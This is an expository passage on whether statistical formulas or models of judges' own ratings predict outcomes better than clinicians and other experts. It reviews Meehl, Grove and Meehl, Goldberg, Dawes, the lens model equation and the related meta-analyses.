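The count did as well as the better psychiatrist in each column, and it made a prediction for every man. The psychiatrists could set aside the hardest cases, which probably raised their percentages in the table. The surviving accounts differ on the details. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and attribute the smaller figure to an error in Meehl's book, since Burgess took 1,000 men from each of three prisons. They also report that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

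In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of new students' grades with those of an equation that used each student's aptitude score and school record. The counsellors had both, along with results from other tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, notes from an earlier interview, and an interview of their own. For men, the equation's predictions correlated .45 with later grades and the counsellors' predictions .35. For women, the correlations were .70 for the equation and .69 for the counsellors.

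The widest gap among the early studies is between Wittman's scale for predicting the response to electroshock and the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that the scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists. The therapy staff rated the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl suspect that some of these staff knew the earlier predictions, which would have raised the psychiatrists' score.

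When Meehl's book came out, there were about 20 studies comparing experts with statistical methods, and in every one the statistical method did as well as the experts or better. (Meehl had credited one study to the clinicians, but a reviewer found an error in its statistics.) The pattern continued in other fields. In 1976 Libby asked loan officers to pick out, from the accounts of 60 firms, the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. The loan officers were right 74% of the time, and a statistical rule was right 82%.

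The Pennsylvania parole interviewers did much worse. None of their ratings predicted what parolees did in the year after release, and the highest correlation was .06. A model using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions, and prison rule violations in the last year) reached .22. With about 630 parolees and only three cues, very little of that correlation is due to chance. Among parolees who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of potential for assault correlated .27 with how serious the crimes were, while past heroin use, recorded as yes or no, correlated .45. The formula still predicted poorly, since a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

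### Adding up the studies

Single studies can mislead, especially if researchers publish the surprising ones. Grove and Meehl summarize 136 studies in English since the 1920s, which Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) analysed in full in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Each study predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical method. The researchers left out studies in which the two methods judged different people or the formula had information that the experts lacked.

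The studies contained 617 comparisons. Grove and colleagues converted hit rates and correlations to a common scale and took the median difference within each study, so that each study counted once. They called a study a tie unless the difference was at least .1, which is roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of .50 and .57. (Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, which is too low.) With the .1 threshold, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

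Those commonly quoted figures come from the end of the range most favourable to formulas. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) took 48 comparisons from their most stringent set of studies. Recht reports that 52% of these favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinicians and 38% were close. The average gain in accuracy was 13%. Both teams drew on the same literature, so their results are not independent.

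The experts did better than the formula in only eight of the 136 studies, although in most of the studies they had all of the formula's information and more. Grove and Meehl looked for something those eight had in common, such as a particular profession or type of prediction, and found nothing. They attributed the eight results to chance and to the experts' extra information. The experts' training and experience made almost no difference to how well they did compared with the formula.

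The ties are harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl count them in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also give a counterexample from the 1990s, when a commercial computer report on a common personality test cost about $30, while clinicians earning $30 an hour took 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the test themselves. Where accuracy is the same, the choice depends on costs like these and on what else people want from the procedure.

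Hiring and admissions are good places to look for an expert advantage, because the judges often know the job or university well. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In each study, a formula and a person combined largely the same information about applicants, although the person sometimes had more.

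| Criterion | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Academic grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues conclude from the first row that using a formula improves the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, which is probably too high. The formulas did better than the experts in all nine samples they list for this criterion, but weighting the correlations by sample size gives about .38 for the formulas and .28 for the experts, an improvement of about a third. The largest gap, .78 against .35, comes from a regression fitted to only 35 people. In the five samples where the formula gave every score equal weight, with nothing fitted to the outcomes, the average gap was .09.

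For two of the five criteria, the formula's advantage disappeared when Kuncel and colleagues applied the strictest correction for fitted weights, though the experts did not outperform it. The studies also covered only people whom an employer or university had accepted, and the performance ratings contained errors. Both flaws tend to make the correlations, and the gap between them, look smaller than they are.

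### Where experts have won

Medicine has produced the clearest exceptions. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 observational studies in which physicians and scoring systems predicted, within a day of admission, which patients would die. It compared their diagnostic odds ratios, meaning the odds that a method predicts death for a patient who dies, divided by the odds that it predicts death for a patient who survives. Both physicians and scoring systems were only moderately accurate, but the physicians' ratio was 1.92 times the scoring systems' (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

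Dawes and colleagues attribute such results to the experts' extra information. In one 1989 study, an intensive-care specialist did better than a score called APACHE-II, but the specialist had also examined the patient, taken a history and read the X-rays. A newer version, APACHE-III, then did better than physicians at predicting who would live to leave hospital. This supports the argument by Dawes and colleagues that valuable information belongs in the formula. But physicians were the better source until the newer score existed, and a hospital can only choose between its doctors and the scores available at the time.

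### Why formulas usually win

When experts predict less accurately than formulas given the same information, two of the reasons are that they don't give the cues the best weights and don't apply their own weights consistently. The lens model equation has a separate term for each. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg found that a regression fitted to clinicians' own past judgments predicted better than the clinicians did, which is hard to explain unless inconsistency made their predictions less accurate.

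In 1972 Einhorn showed that experts can supply valid information and still combine it badly. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, and rated nine features of each slide and the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly. Meehl compared combining information in one's head to guessing the total for a heap of supermarket purchases by looking them over, when the clerk could add it up.

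Clinicians may reply that they work out how a particular patient's mind works and predict from that, rather than adding up cues. Grove and Meehl answer that this requires three things that astronomers have and psychologists lack: a fairly complete theory, knowledge of all the relevant facts about the case, and accurate ways of measuring them. Whom a parolee happens to meet in the first week out of prison may matter a great deal, and nobody can know it in advance. A formula derived from past cases allows for such accidents because they also affected the outcomes used to set its weights, whereas someone predicting from a causal story about the parolee has to guess at them.

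The last reason is that experts get little systematic feedback. Dawes and colleagues suggest that few clinical psychologists check their diagnoses years later against how their clients' lives turned out, using written records to guard against the feeling that they knew it all along. A formula's weights come from such records. But in 1965 Goldberg gave judges the right answer immediately after each of 861 diagnoses from a personality test, and they still did much worse than an equation that gave four of the test's scores equal weight. This fits the finding in the last section that people learn little from noisy outcomes, whereas a statistician can average the noise over hundreds of cases.

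Explaining a past outcome also feels much like being able to predict it. Dawes and colleagues note that people who know an outcome can usually find earlier events that seem to account for it, but don't notice others who went through the same events and ended up differently.

### Recht's argument from averages

Recht uses a standard result from statistical decision theory to argue that the formula wins almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest.

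Suppose every case i has recorded data x<sub>i</sub> and an outcome y<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the event happens (a parolee fails, say) and 0 if it doesn't. A method gives a prediction p<sub>i</sub> for each case. Everyone agrees in advance on a penalty S(p, y) for predicting p when the outcome is y, and the best method is the one with the lowest average penalty over all N cases:

average penalty = (1/N) × Σ S(p<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

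Under Meehl's rules, a method has only the recorded data to go on, so it must give cases with identical data the same prediction, p(x). We can therefore sort the cases into groups with the same x. Let n<sub>x</sub> be the number of cases in a group and q<sub>x</sub> the fraction of them in which the event happened. The sum then becomes

average penalty = Σ (n<sub>x</sub>/N) × [q<sub>x</sub> S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q<sub>x</sub>) S(p(x), 0)],

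with one term for each group. Each prediction appears in only one term, so we can minimize the terms separately. The best prediction for a group depends only on the penalty and on q<sub>x</sub>, the group's outcome rate. Nothing else about the individuals matters.

For example, suppose 200 parolees have identical records and 50 of them fail, so q is .25. If the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², the best p minimizes the average penalty, .25(1 − p)² + .75p². Setting the derivative to zero gives p = .25, the group's failure rate. If the penalty counts wrong yes-or-no predictions, the best choice is to predict success for all 200 and be wrong 50 times. If the board regards a missed failure as five times as bad as a false alarm, predicting success for everyone gives a total penalty of 250 and predicting failure for everyone gives 150, so the best choice is to predict failure for all 200.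 Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of penalty determines the best prediction.

With the squared error it is also easy to calculate what an expert loses by treating identical records differently. Within one group, the expert's average penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p̄ − q)² + Var(p) − 2 Cov(p, y),

where p̄ is the average of the expert's predictions. The first term is the penalty for simply predicting the group's rate. The second is the cost of being too high or too low on average, and the third is the cost of varying. The last term is the expert's only chance of winning. It reduces the penalty if the expert gives higher forecasts to the people who do go on to fail, which requires information that isn't in the record.

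Suppose the expert's forecasts for the 200 parolees average .25, the correct rate, with a standard deviation of .20. Their variance adds .04 to the penalty. To do as well as a forecast of .25 for everyone, they must correlate about .23 with the outcomes *among people whose records are identical*. The closest measure in the lens model studies is C, which averaged .05 overall and .17 for experts. If the standard deviation were .10, the expert would need a correlation of only about .12. So experts with a little private knowledge can improve on the rate by making small adjustments, but large ones will usually make their forecasts worse.

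### What the argument leaves out

The proof assumes that we know every group's rate, and in practice nobody does. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Burgess's 21 factors allow more than two million combinations, far more than there were men in the study. Burgess had to simplify by assuming that all factors count equally, and any regression makes similar assumptions. Recht's argument therefore shows that some rule is best, but not that the rule a hospital or parole board has is better than its staff. Grove and Meehl make the same distinction when they say that "Omniscient Jones" knows the best formula and the statistician doesn't. They are sure that the statistician will come closer to it than the clinician, provided the job is done properly. Recht lists ways it may not be, such as using too few or too many cues, or having gaps in the data. Only the comparative studies can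 show how often these problems matter.

The argument also applies only to recorded information. It doesn't cover cases where a person notices something that isn't in the record, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Less information now falls outside its scope, because language models can process doctors' notes that no formula could have used in 1954.

Formulas also work only if the past is a guide to the future. Recht regards this as the most worrying condition, because populations change faster than people update their formulas. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, but medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they lose accuracy within years. Grove and Meehl argue that a changing world misleads clinicians as well, since they learned from the same past. That is true, but a clinician may hear about a new drug or law the week it arrives, whereas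 a formula stays the same until someone updates it. In 1980 Rubin showed a cautious way to update formulas, in a study that predicted students' performance at 82 law schools from their college grades and admission test scores. He moved each school's weights part of the way towards the average of all the schools. These weights generally predicted new students' results better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average.

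Comparing experts with formulas also requires agreement on how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that doctors and rules probably differ mainly in how much evidence they require before they call a patient ill. A method that calls more people ill misses fewer diagnoses but raises more false alarms. Which method is better for a given disease therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is, so counting correct answers isn't enough to decide. Recht adds that a family doctor or a judge often considers benefits that no score includes, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

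Finally, predicting an outcome differs from choosing an action. Grove and Meehl argue that anyone who chooses a treatment is implicitly predicting that it will help. But this takes two predictions, one for each option, and the records usually contain outcomes only for the option chosen. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of notes first posted in 2004, endorses the legal scholar Sonja Starr's version of this point, that a person's risk of reoffending under current conditions differs from the effect of a longer sentence on that risk. Parole records show how released prisoners behaved, but not what a further year in prison would have changed. A formula with the best possible penalty score could therefore still be a poor guide to whom to release.

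### Holt's objections and the replies

The psychologist Robert Holt complained from 1958 on that the studies tested "naive" clinicians, who judged people without first studying what the outcome depended on. He expected "sophisticated" clinicians, who had done so, to be more accurate. Grove and Meehl answer that most working clinicians are naive in this sense, so the studies reflect ordinary practice. They also see a double standard in letting clinicians learn from their mistakes without letting statisticians improve the formula in the same way, and the improved formula would apply the lesson every time. The hiring studies come closer to Holt's conditions because their assessors knew the jobs and organizations, and the formulas still did better.

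Critics have also found faults in individual studies. Clinicians' predictions of which patients on a psychiatric ward would become violent may have looked poor only because the staff took precautions with the patients they named. The Pennsylvania interviewers may have kept the most dangerous men in prison, where no one could check the interviewers' predictions. Dawes and colleagues reply that such critics need a new excuse for every study, whereas one explanation, that formulas predict better, covers them all. That reply works for exams and bankruptcies, where nobody acts on the forecast, but it is weaker for violence and parole, where people nearly always do and the same flaw therefore recurs from study to study.

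*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* raises a doubt that Brunswik would have recognized. Other research finds that people judge everyday problems well when the problems are presented in the usual way. The experiments with experts may not reproduce natural conditions, or clinical work may lack whatever makes everyday judgment good. The text leaves open which explanation is right. Studies of real decisions, such as those about Pennsylvania's parolees, suggest that artificial conditions aren't the whole explanation.

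Dawes tested the belief, common among professionals, that they would spot an exceptional person whom a formula undervalues. He did this at Oregon while testing a rule for screening out weak applicants. He told the rest of the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed, but he secretly added some who had failed and who seemed to him to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a similar strength. This shows that the committee agreed with the rule, but it doesn't show that their shared judgment was right.

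Meehl's book ends with the clinician who says "This time I'm surer." Meehl proposes counting how often the clinician is right when he feels sure, and ignoring the feeling if the actuarial table still does better. He concludes, "Always the actuary will have the final word." *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* later covered 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians who judged mental health or psychological questions, and found a correlation of .15 between confidence and accuracy. Clinicians are right a little more often when they feel sure, but not enough to justify much trust in the feeling.

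In 1986 Holt wrote that clinicians who still believed they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were foolish and at times unethical. He protested that he had been trying to mediate, and that Meehl was charging through "an open door". Grove and Meehl treat this as conceding the original point. Holt conceded less, since someone can deny that clinicians predict *everything* better and still think that they predict some things better, or that their judgments would improve a formula.

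## Replacing judges with models of their own judgments

An actuarial formula needs records of what happened in past cases, which many professionals don't have. A researcher can still try to improve the suicide prevention psychologist's ratings by fitting a regression to past ratings and using it to rate the next callers. It seems odd that this could work, because the regression contains nothing about suicide that the psychologist didn't already know.

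Goldberg thought a model of a judge could be more accurate than the judge because people are unreliable. A clinician "has his days", and someone who is bored, tired or distracted gives different ratings to identical callers. This random variation can only lower accuracy, and a regression fitted to the ratings leaves most of it out. Goldberg supposed that a psychologist's ratings correlated .40 with the truth and asked whether that could rise to .50 without any outcome data. In lens model terms, it could if the psychologist's consistency (R<sub>s</sub>) were .80 and every departure from the regression's weighted sum were noise, since .50 × .80 = .40.

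### Building the model

The procedure has four steps.

1. The researcher lists the cues that the judge might use and expresses each as a number. Armstrong recommends asking several experts, because people don't always know what influences them. An interviewer may believe that only job skills matter and still respond to a candidate's height or accent. The list should be short, since regressions seldom cope well with more than about five cues.
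2. The judge makes a prediction for each of a batch of cases. Armstrong suggests more than 100 if the cases are real, because real cues overlap and contain errors. Twenty may be enough if the researcher invents the cases and keeps the cues unrelated to one another.
3. The researcher regresses the judge's predictions on the cues. Armstrong advises dropping any cue whose weight has the opposite sign from what the judge believes.
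4. For each new case, a clerk enters the cues into the equation and uses the result as the prediction. The judge doesn't look at the case.

Goldberg reported that for many kinds of clinical decision, such an equation predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own earlier answers do. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called these models "paramorphic", because they reproduce a judge's answers but not the thinking behind them.

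The model of the imaginary admissions committee has a validity of .80, far above the committee's own .20 and equal to that of the formula fitted to the later ratings. The model matches the formula only because the grade average is the sole cue, and any positive weight on it ranks the students in the same order. With several cues, a model of a judge normally predicts less well than a regression on the outcomes.

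### From corn judges to factory managers

The idea is older than Burgess's parole study. In the early 1900s Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", argued that one could improve a job by observing it systematically, but he applied this only to manual work. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed applying it to thinking. Dawes recounts that Wallace suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

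Wallace drew on a 1917 study by Hughes, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another. Hughes fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. The model matched those ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. This was because the experts relied too much on the length of the ear, as the model's weights showed. Hughes didn't report how accurate the experts were, so nobody could tell whether the model predicted better than they did.

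Yntema and Torgerson (1961) came to the idea from engineering. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, they wanted people and computers to share the work in systems that have to respond immediately. In *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, they proposed that a person tell the computer how to make the decisions and then let it make them.

Yntema and Torgerson's experiment used 180 ellipses that differed in size, shape and colour. They calculated each ellipse's "worth" by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, so no weighted sum of the features could reproduce it exactly. Six people judged all 180 ellipses every day for 11 days, hearing the correct answer after each one, and then judged them without feedback on the twelfth day. Their judgments correlated .84 with the true worth on average, and models of their judgments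 correlated .89. Models that used the weights the participants said they gave to each feature also reached .89. The participants had learned which features mattered, but they didn't apply that knowledge consistently.

A weighted sum did well here because the worth rose with each feature, whatever the values of the other two. The best possible weighted sum correlated .97 with the true worth.

In 1963 Edward Bowman made a similar argument about managers, who he thought followed a sensible policy erratically. He examined production decisions at four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. According to Armstrong, a regression on the managers' own past decisions would have done better than the managers at three of the four. In 1969 Kunreuther estimated that a two-variable model, built partly in this way, would have let an electronics firm hold 25% less stock and still improve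 its service. In 1974 Moskowitz gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none of them did better than the model of their own decisions. These studies measured performance by cost or service, and the models produced decisions as well as predictions.

Researchers in these fields mostly didn't know of each other's work until Dawes reviewed it in 1971. He also coined the name "bootstrapping", as if the judges were lifting themselves by their own bootstraps.

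### The break-even condition

The lens model equation shows exactly when a model predicts better than the judge. A model applies the judge's weights with an R<sub>s</sub> of 1, so its validity is

r<sub>m</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub>.

Goldberg subtracted the judge's validity from this to get the model's advantage:

**r<sub>m</sub> − r<sub>a</sub> = G R<sub>e</sub> (1 − R<sub>s</sub>) − C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)**

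The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the weighted sum. The second term, which is subtracted, is the accuracy the judge gains if those departures tend to be in the right direction. For the admissions committee, the first term is 1 × .80 × .50 = .40. The committee's departures were mostly in the wrong direction (C was negative), so subtracting the second term adds .20. The total is .60, the difference between .80 and .20.

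Setting the advantage to zero gives the value of C at which judge and model are equally accurate. Since 1 − R<sub>s</sub>² = (1 − R<sub>s</sub>)(1 + R<sub>s</sub>), the expression simplifies to

C* = G × R<sub>e</sub>/√(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √((1 − R<sub>s</sub>)/(1 + R<sub>s</sub>)).

The judge predicts more accurately than the model of their judgments if C is above C*. The table gives C* for a judge whose weights match the environment moderately well (G = .70).

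| | R<sub>s</sub> = .60 | R<sub>s</sub> = .80 | R<sub>s</sub> = .95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R<sub>e</sub> = .40 | .15 | .10 | .05 |
| R<sub>e</sub> = .60 | .26 | .18 | .08 |
| R<sub>e</sub> = .80 | .47 | .31 | .15 |

To beat the model, a judge needs a lot of insight that the model doesn't capture when the cues predict the criterion well, and much less when the cues are weak or the judgments are close to a weighted sum of the cues (R<sub>s</sub> near 1). If the cues predict the criterion perfectly, the model always beats a judge who has positive validity but isn't perfectly consistent. As R<sub>s</sub> approaches 1, the difference in validity between judge and model approaches zero.

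If a judge's weights point the wrong way, G is negative, and a model would do more harm than the judge by applying those weights more consistently. Someone without outcome data can't calculate G or C, so they have to assume the judge is broadly right about the cues and has little valid insight beyond them.

### Goldberg's twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg tested the method on 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. The cues were each patient's 11 scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a widely used personality questionnaire. Meehl had collected the scores from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. He then had 29 clinical psychologists use only the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The task should have favoured the clinicians, because MMPI users generally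 believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any sum of them.

For the average clinician, G was .68, R<sub>e</sub> was .46, R<sub>s</sub> was .77 and C was .08. The model therefore gains .68 × .46 × .23 = .072 in validity from consistency and loses .08 × .89 × .64 = .046 by leaving out the clinician's valid departures from it. The net gain of about .03 matches the difference between Goldberg's average validities, which were .28 for the clinicians and .31 for their models. The clinicians' C was more than half of the roughly .13 they would have needed to match their models.

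Twenty-five of the 29 clinicians predicted less accurately than their own models. (Dawes later wrote 26, but Goldberg's table shows 25.) None of the other four beat their model by more than .01 in validity, and the largest advantage for a model was .07. The best clinician had a validity of .39 and the best model .43, though that model wasn't necessarily the best clinician's. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses reached .46.

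Goldberg also built each model from some of the patients and compared it with the clinician on the rest. The models still did better in 86% of comparisons when he built them from half of the patients, in 79% when he used about 123, and in 72% when he used only 86. Using few cases hurts a model of a judge less than it would an actuarial formula, because the model is fitted to judgments rather than outcomes and so can't pick up chance patterns in the outcomes. It can still pick up the judge's random errors. In one hospital's sample of 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians when Goldberg used every case, but only 62% did when he built them from 33 patients, three for each cue.

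The gain of .03 is small, and differences between the samples make it less certain. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, explains that for more than half of the patients, the hospital staff already had the MMPI scores when they made the diagnosis used as the criterion. The average model beat the average clinician in all three samples of this kind. In the three samples where the staff hadn't seen the scores, the models did better than the clinicians in the two smaller ones, of 77 and 42 patients, and worse in the largest, of 181.

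The clinicians' weights also matched the diagnoses better where the staff had seen the scores, with G between .50 and .74 in those samples and between .24 and .38 in the others. The hospital staff probably interpreted the scores much as the 29 clinicians did, which would raise G and with it the model's advantage. In the sample of 181, G was only .24, and C was .19, above the break-even value of about .06. The clinicians in that sample beat their models by .07 on average.

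### Averaging the judges instead

Goldberg then averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. These averages correlated .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .28 for the typical clinician and .31 for the typical model. Fitting a model to the averages lowered the correlation to .33.

The equation also explains this result. Random errors in different clinicians' ratings largely cancel out, so R<sub>s</sub> rose from .77 to .89 and left little inconsistency for a model to remove. The clinicians' shared insights didn't cancel out, and C rose from .08 to .13. The break-even value of C for the averaged ratings is only about .09.

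Averaging is therefore the better method when accuracy matters more than effort, but it requires all 29 clinicians to judge every case. As a compromise, Goldberg suggested modelling the average rating, since the equation (.33) still predicted better than a typical clinician and needed no further work from the clinicians. He would have preferred to find the one clinician whose model beat the average, but he saw no reliable way to do this without outcome data. A clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse.

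Other researchers have obtained mixed results with fewer judges. A model of 16 sales managers' pooled predictions of insurance agents' performance did no better than the pooled predictions themselves. At Oregon, where a median of five people rated each applicant to the psychology department, a model of the admissions committee's average rating did better than the rating. Averaging five people's ratings cancels out less of their error than averaging 29 people's. Armstrong describes the Oregon model's correlation with students' later success as roughly twice the committee's, but Dawes's 1979 article gives .25 for the model and .19 for the committee, and the comparison included only about 20 students.

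### What the clinicians saw in the scores

The clinicians' C of .08 suggests that they knew something the weighted sums left out. Goldberg looked for it in 1971 by testing 65 rules that clinicians used to interpret patterns of MMPI scores. Only one was significantly related to the part of the diagnosis that a weighted sum missed, which is about what chance alone would produce.

Ganzach first looked for patterns in the clinicians' ratings that a weighted sum of the scores didn't capture, then checked whether the same patterns helped to predict the diagnoses. Two of them did. One involved the MMPI scores that tend to be high in psychotic patients. The clinicians rated a patient with one high and one low score of this type as more likely to be psychotic than a patient with two moderate scores and the same average. They were right, probably because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough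 for the diagnosis. A similar rule applied to the scores that tend to be high in neurotic patients.

Ganzach added these two measures of spread to Goldberg's 1965 sum of five scores, the best formula then known. With weights estimated on other patients, the formula's correlation with the 861 diagnoses rose from .44 to .46. Across the 29 clinicians, attention to the spread of the psychotic scores correlated .57 with C. The rules held for the patients whose hospital staff hadn't seen the scores, so the staff's use of the test doesn't explain the rules.

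The gain was small, but it came from knowledge that Goldberg's direct search had missed. A researcher who models a judge could therefore study the judge's departures from the model instead of discarding them. The researcher would still need some outcomes to tell which departures are useful. Ganzach had found another pattern in the clinicians' ratings that was absent from the diagnoses, and only a comparison with the diagnoses could distinguish it from the useful patterns.

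### Libby's loan officers

In 1976 Robert Libby published a study that Dawes regarded as the only exception to the success of these models. Loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large banks in Philadelphia, used five financial ratios they had asked for to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly and models of their judgments classified 43.3. The difference was only about one firm, but it was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers did better than their models.

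Goldberg reanalysed the data that year and found that many of the ratios were highly skewed. Suppose most firms have a ratio between 0 and 2 and one firm has a ratio of 40. An officer may think 40 no safer than 3, but a straight-line regression treats the step from 3 to 40 as many times more important than the step from 1 to 2. The extreme firm then distorts the weight that the model applies to that ratio for every other firm. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and fitted the models again, and 72% of them beat the officers.

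Goldberg's reply is sound, because his rescaling used only the ratios, so anyone building such a model without knowing which firms failed could have done the same. Much of the officers' apparent advantage came from using the recorded ratios in a sensible nonlinear way, which a better-built model could also do. But the reversal also means that the result depends on how carefully someone prepares the cues. The 72% counts only wins and doesn't show how much more accurate the winners were. When Libby showed the officers ten of the firms a second time, they gave the same answer in 89% of cases, so a model had little inconsistency to remove.

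### How large the gain is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model equation with data from many studies to work out when models of judges succeed. He concluded that they improve judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", and that people could therefore use them blindly where outcomes are missing or vague.

Armstrong later counted 11 published comparisons of forecasting accuracy. The models did better than the judges in eight, worse in one and about the same in two. He rated the gains himself, after sending his summaries to the researchers for checking, and called most of them substantial. The table gives pairs of average validities for six tasks, the first five from Dawes and the last from Armstrong.

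| Judges | What they predicted | Judges | Their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinical psychologists | Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 |
| Illinois graduate students | Other students' first-year grades | .33 | .50 |
| Oregon graduate students | The same first-year grades | .37 | .43 |
| Oregon admissions committee | Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 |
| Six trained volunteers | Worth of ellipses | .84 | .89 |
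| 116 Israeli army interviewers | Conscripts' disciplinary offences | .23 | .22 |

Two groups of graduate students predicted the same grades from the same ten cues, and modelling helped the Illinois group far more (.17) than the Oregon group (.06). The grades were equally predictable for both groups, so the difference must lie in the judges. If C was zero in both groups, the Illinois students had an R<sub>s</sub> of about .66 and the Oregon students about .86. The Illinois students used better weights on average but applied them less consistently. Every Illinois student's model predicted better than the student did.

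In the Israeli study, by far the largest in the table with 26,197 conscripts, the models did worse than the interviewers. Armstrong attributes this to a wrong rule. The interviewers gave credit for independence, which has no obvious connection with staying out of trouble, and the models counted it every time. This can't be the whole explanation. Wrong weights lower G and so reduce what a model can gain, but as long as G is positive, a model does worse than the judge only if the judge's departures from the weighted sum are also valid. The interviewers had met the conscripts, and their overall ratings probably contained useful information that the six separate ratings in the model didn't.

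Across the studies in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, models of the judges would have had a mean validity of .64, against .55 for the judges. These figures come from the same cases used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases provide a real test. The models were more valid on average in every category of task they examined, but the size of the advantage varied widely.

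The models' advantage was .11 for novices, .05 for people with some training and .01 for experts. It was .10 when the experimenter supplied the cue values and .05 when judges had to work them out. It was smaller in field studies (.06) than in the laboratory (.10), and smaller when the cues overlapped strongly (.04) than when they were unrelated (.11). C was higher for experts and for judges who worked out the cue values themselves, which fits the models' smaller advantage in those groups.

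Professionals who judge real cases from material they interpret themselves resemble the people in expert and field studies more than the novices in laboratory studies. For them, Camerer's "slightly" is a better guide than the average difference of .09 between .64 and .55. A gain of a few hundredths may still be worth having if it takes almost no effort, but it won't make up for a poorly chosen set of cues.

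### When the judge's rule is wrong

Modelling a judge removes the judge's random errors but keeps the systematic ones. In 1984 Werner and colleagues asked 15 psychiatrists which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. The psychiatrists' predictions correlated .49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness correlated −.03 with actual assaults over the following week. Previous assaults did predict violence. A model of these psychiatrists would have consistently flagged suspicious patients. Armstrong gives academic publishing as another example. Experiments suggest that reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings would benefit from inconsistent reviewers.

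A model can at least expose a systematic error, as the weights for the corn judges exposed their preference for long ears. Someone who knows the subject can question a weight without waiting for outcomes, and a researcher with even a few outcomes can start to correct it.

With plenty of outcome data, there is little reason to model the judge. In a 1994 study by Ashton, Ashton and Davis, 13 managers predicted how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Models of the managers' judgments had an average error 6.4% lower than the managers' own, and the models' largest errors were 20% smaller. A formula fitted to the actual sales was more accurate than either.

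The method also saves time. Armstrong describes a hospital where 12 physicians chose interns from 200 applicants. Each physician spent about eight minutes on every file, and then all of them met for two full days, which comes to about 64 days of physicians' time. A clerk could enter the same data into a model in less than a day. Few organisations have adopted the method. In the early 1970s Armstrong tried to sell the idea to Ed Snider, the owner of the Philadelphia Flyers ice hockey team, but the team already chose players this way. When Armstrong asked whether he worried that his rivals would copy the method, Snider said he didn't, because "they have too much confidence in their own judgment."

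Goldberg and Bowman both believed that the models worked because they captured a judge's policy and left out the lapses. Testing this requires comparing the judge's weights with weights that don't come from the judge. Dawes and Corrigan made that comparison in 1974 and found that random weights, with only their signs fixed in advance, predicted about as well.

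## Why rough weights predict almost as well as the best ones

Dawes at first agreed with Goldberg and Bowman about why models of judges work, but in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) he wrote, "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether any formula whose weights had the right signs would beat a judge, wherever the weights came from. The idea had seemed too absurd to check until he asked a research assistant to try random weights.

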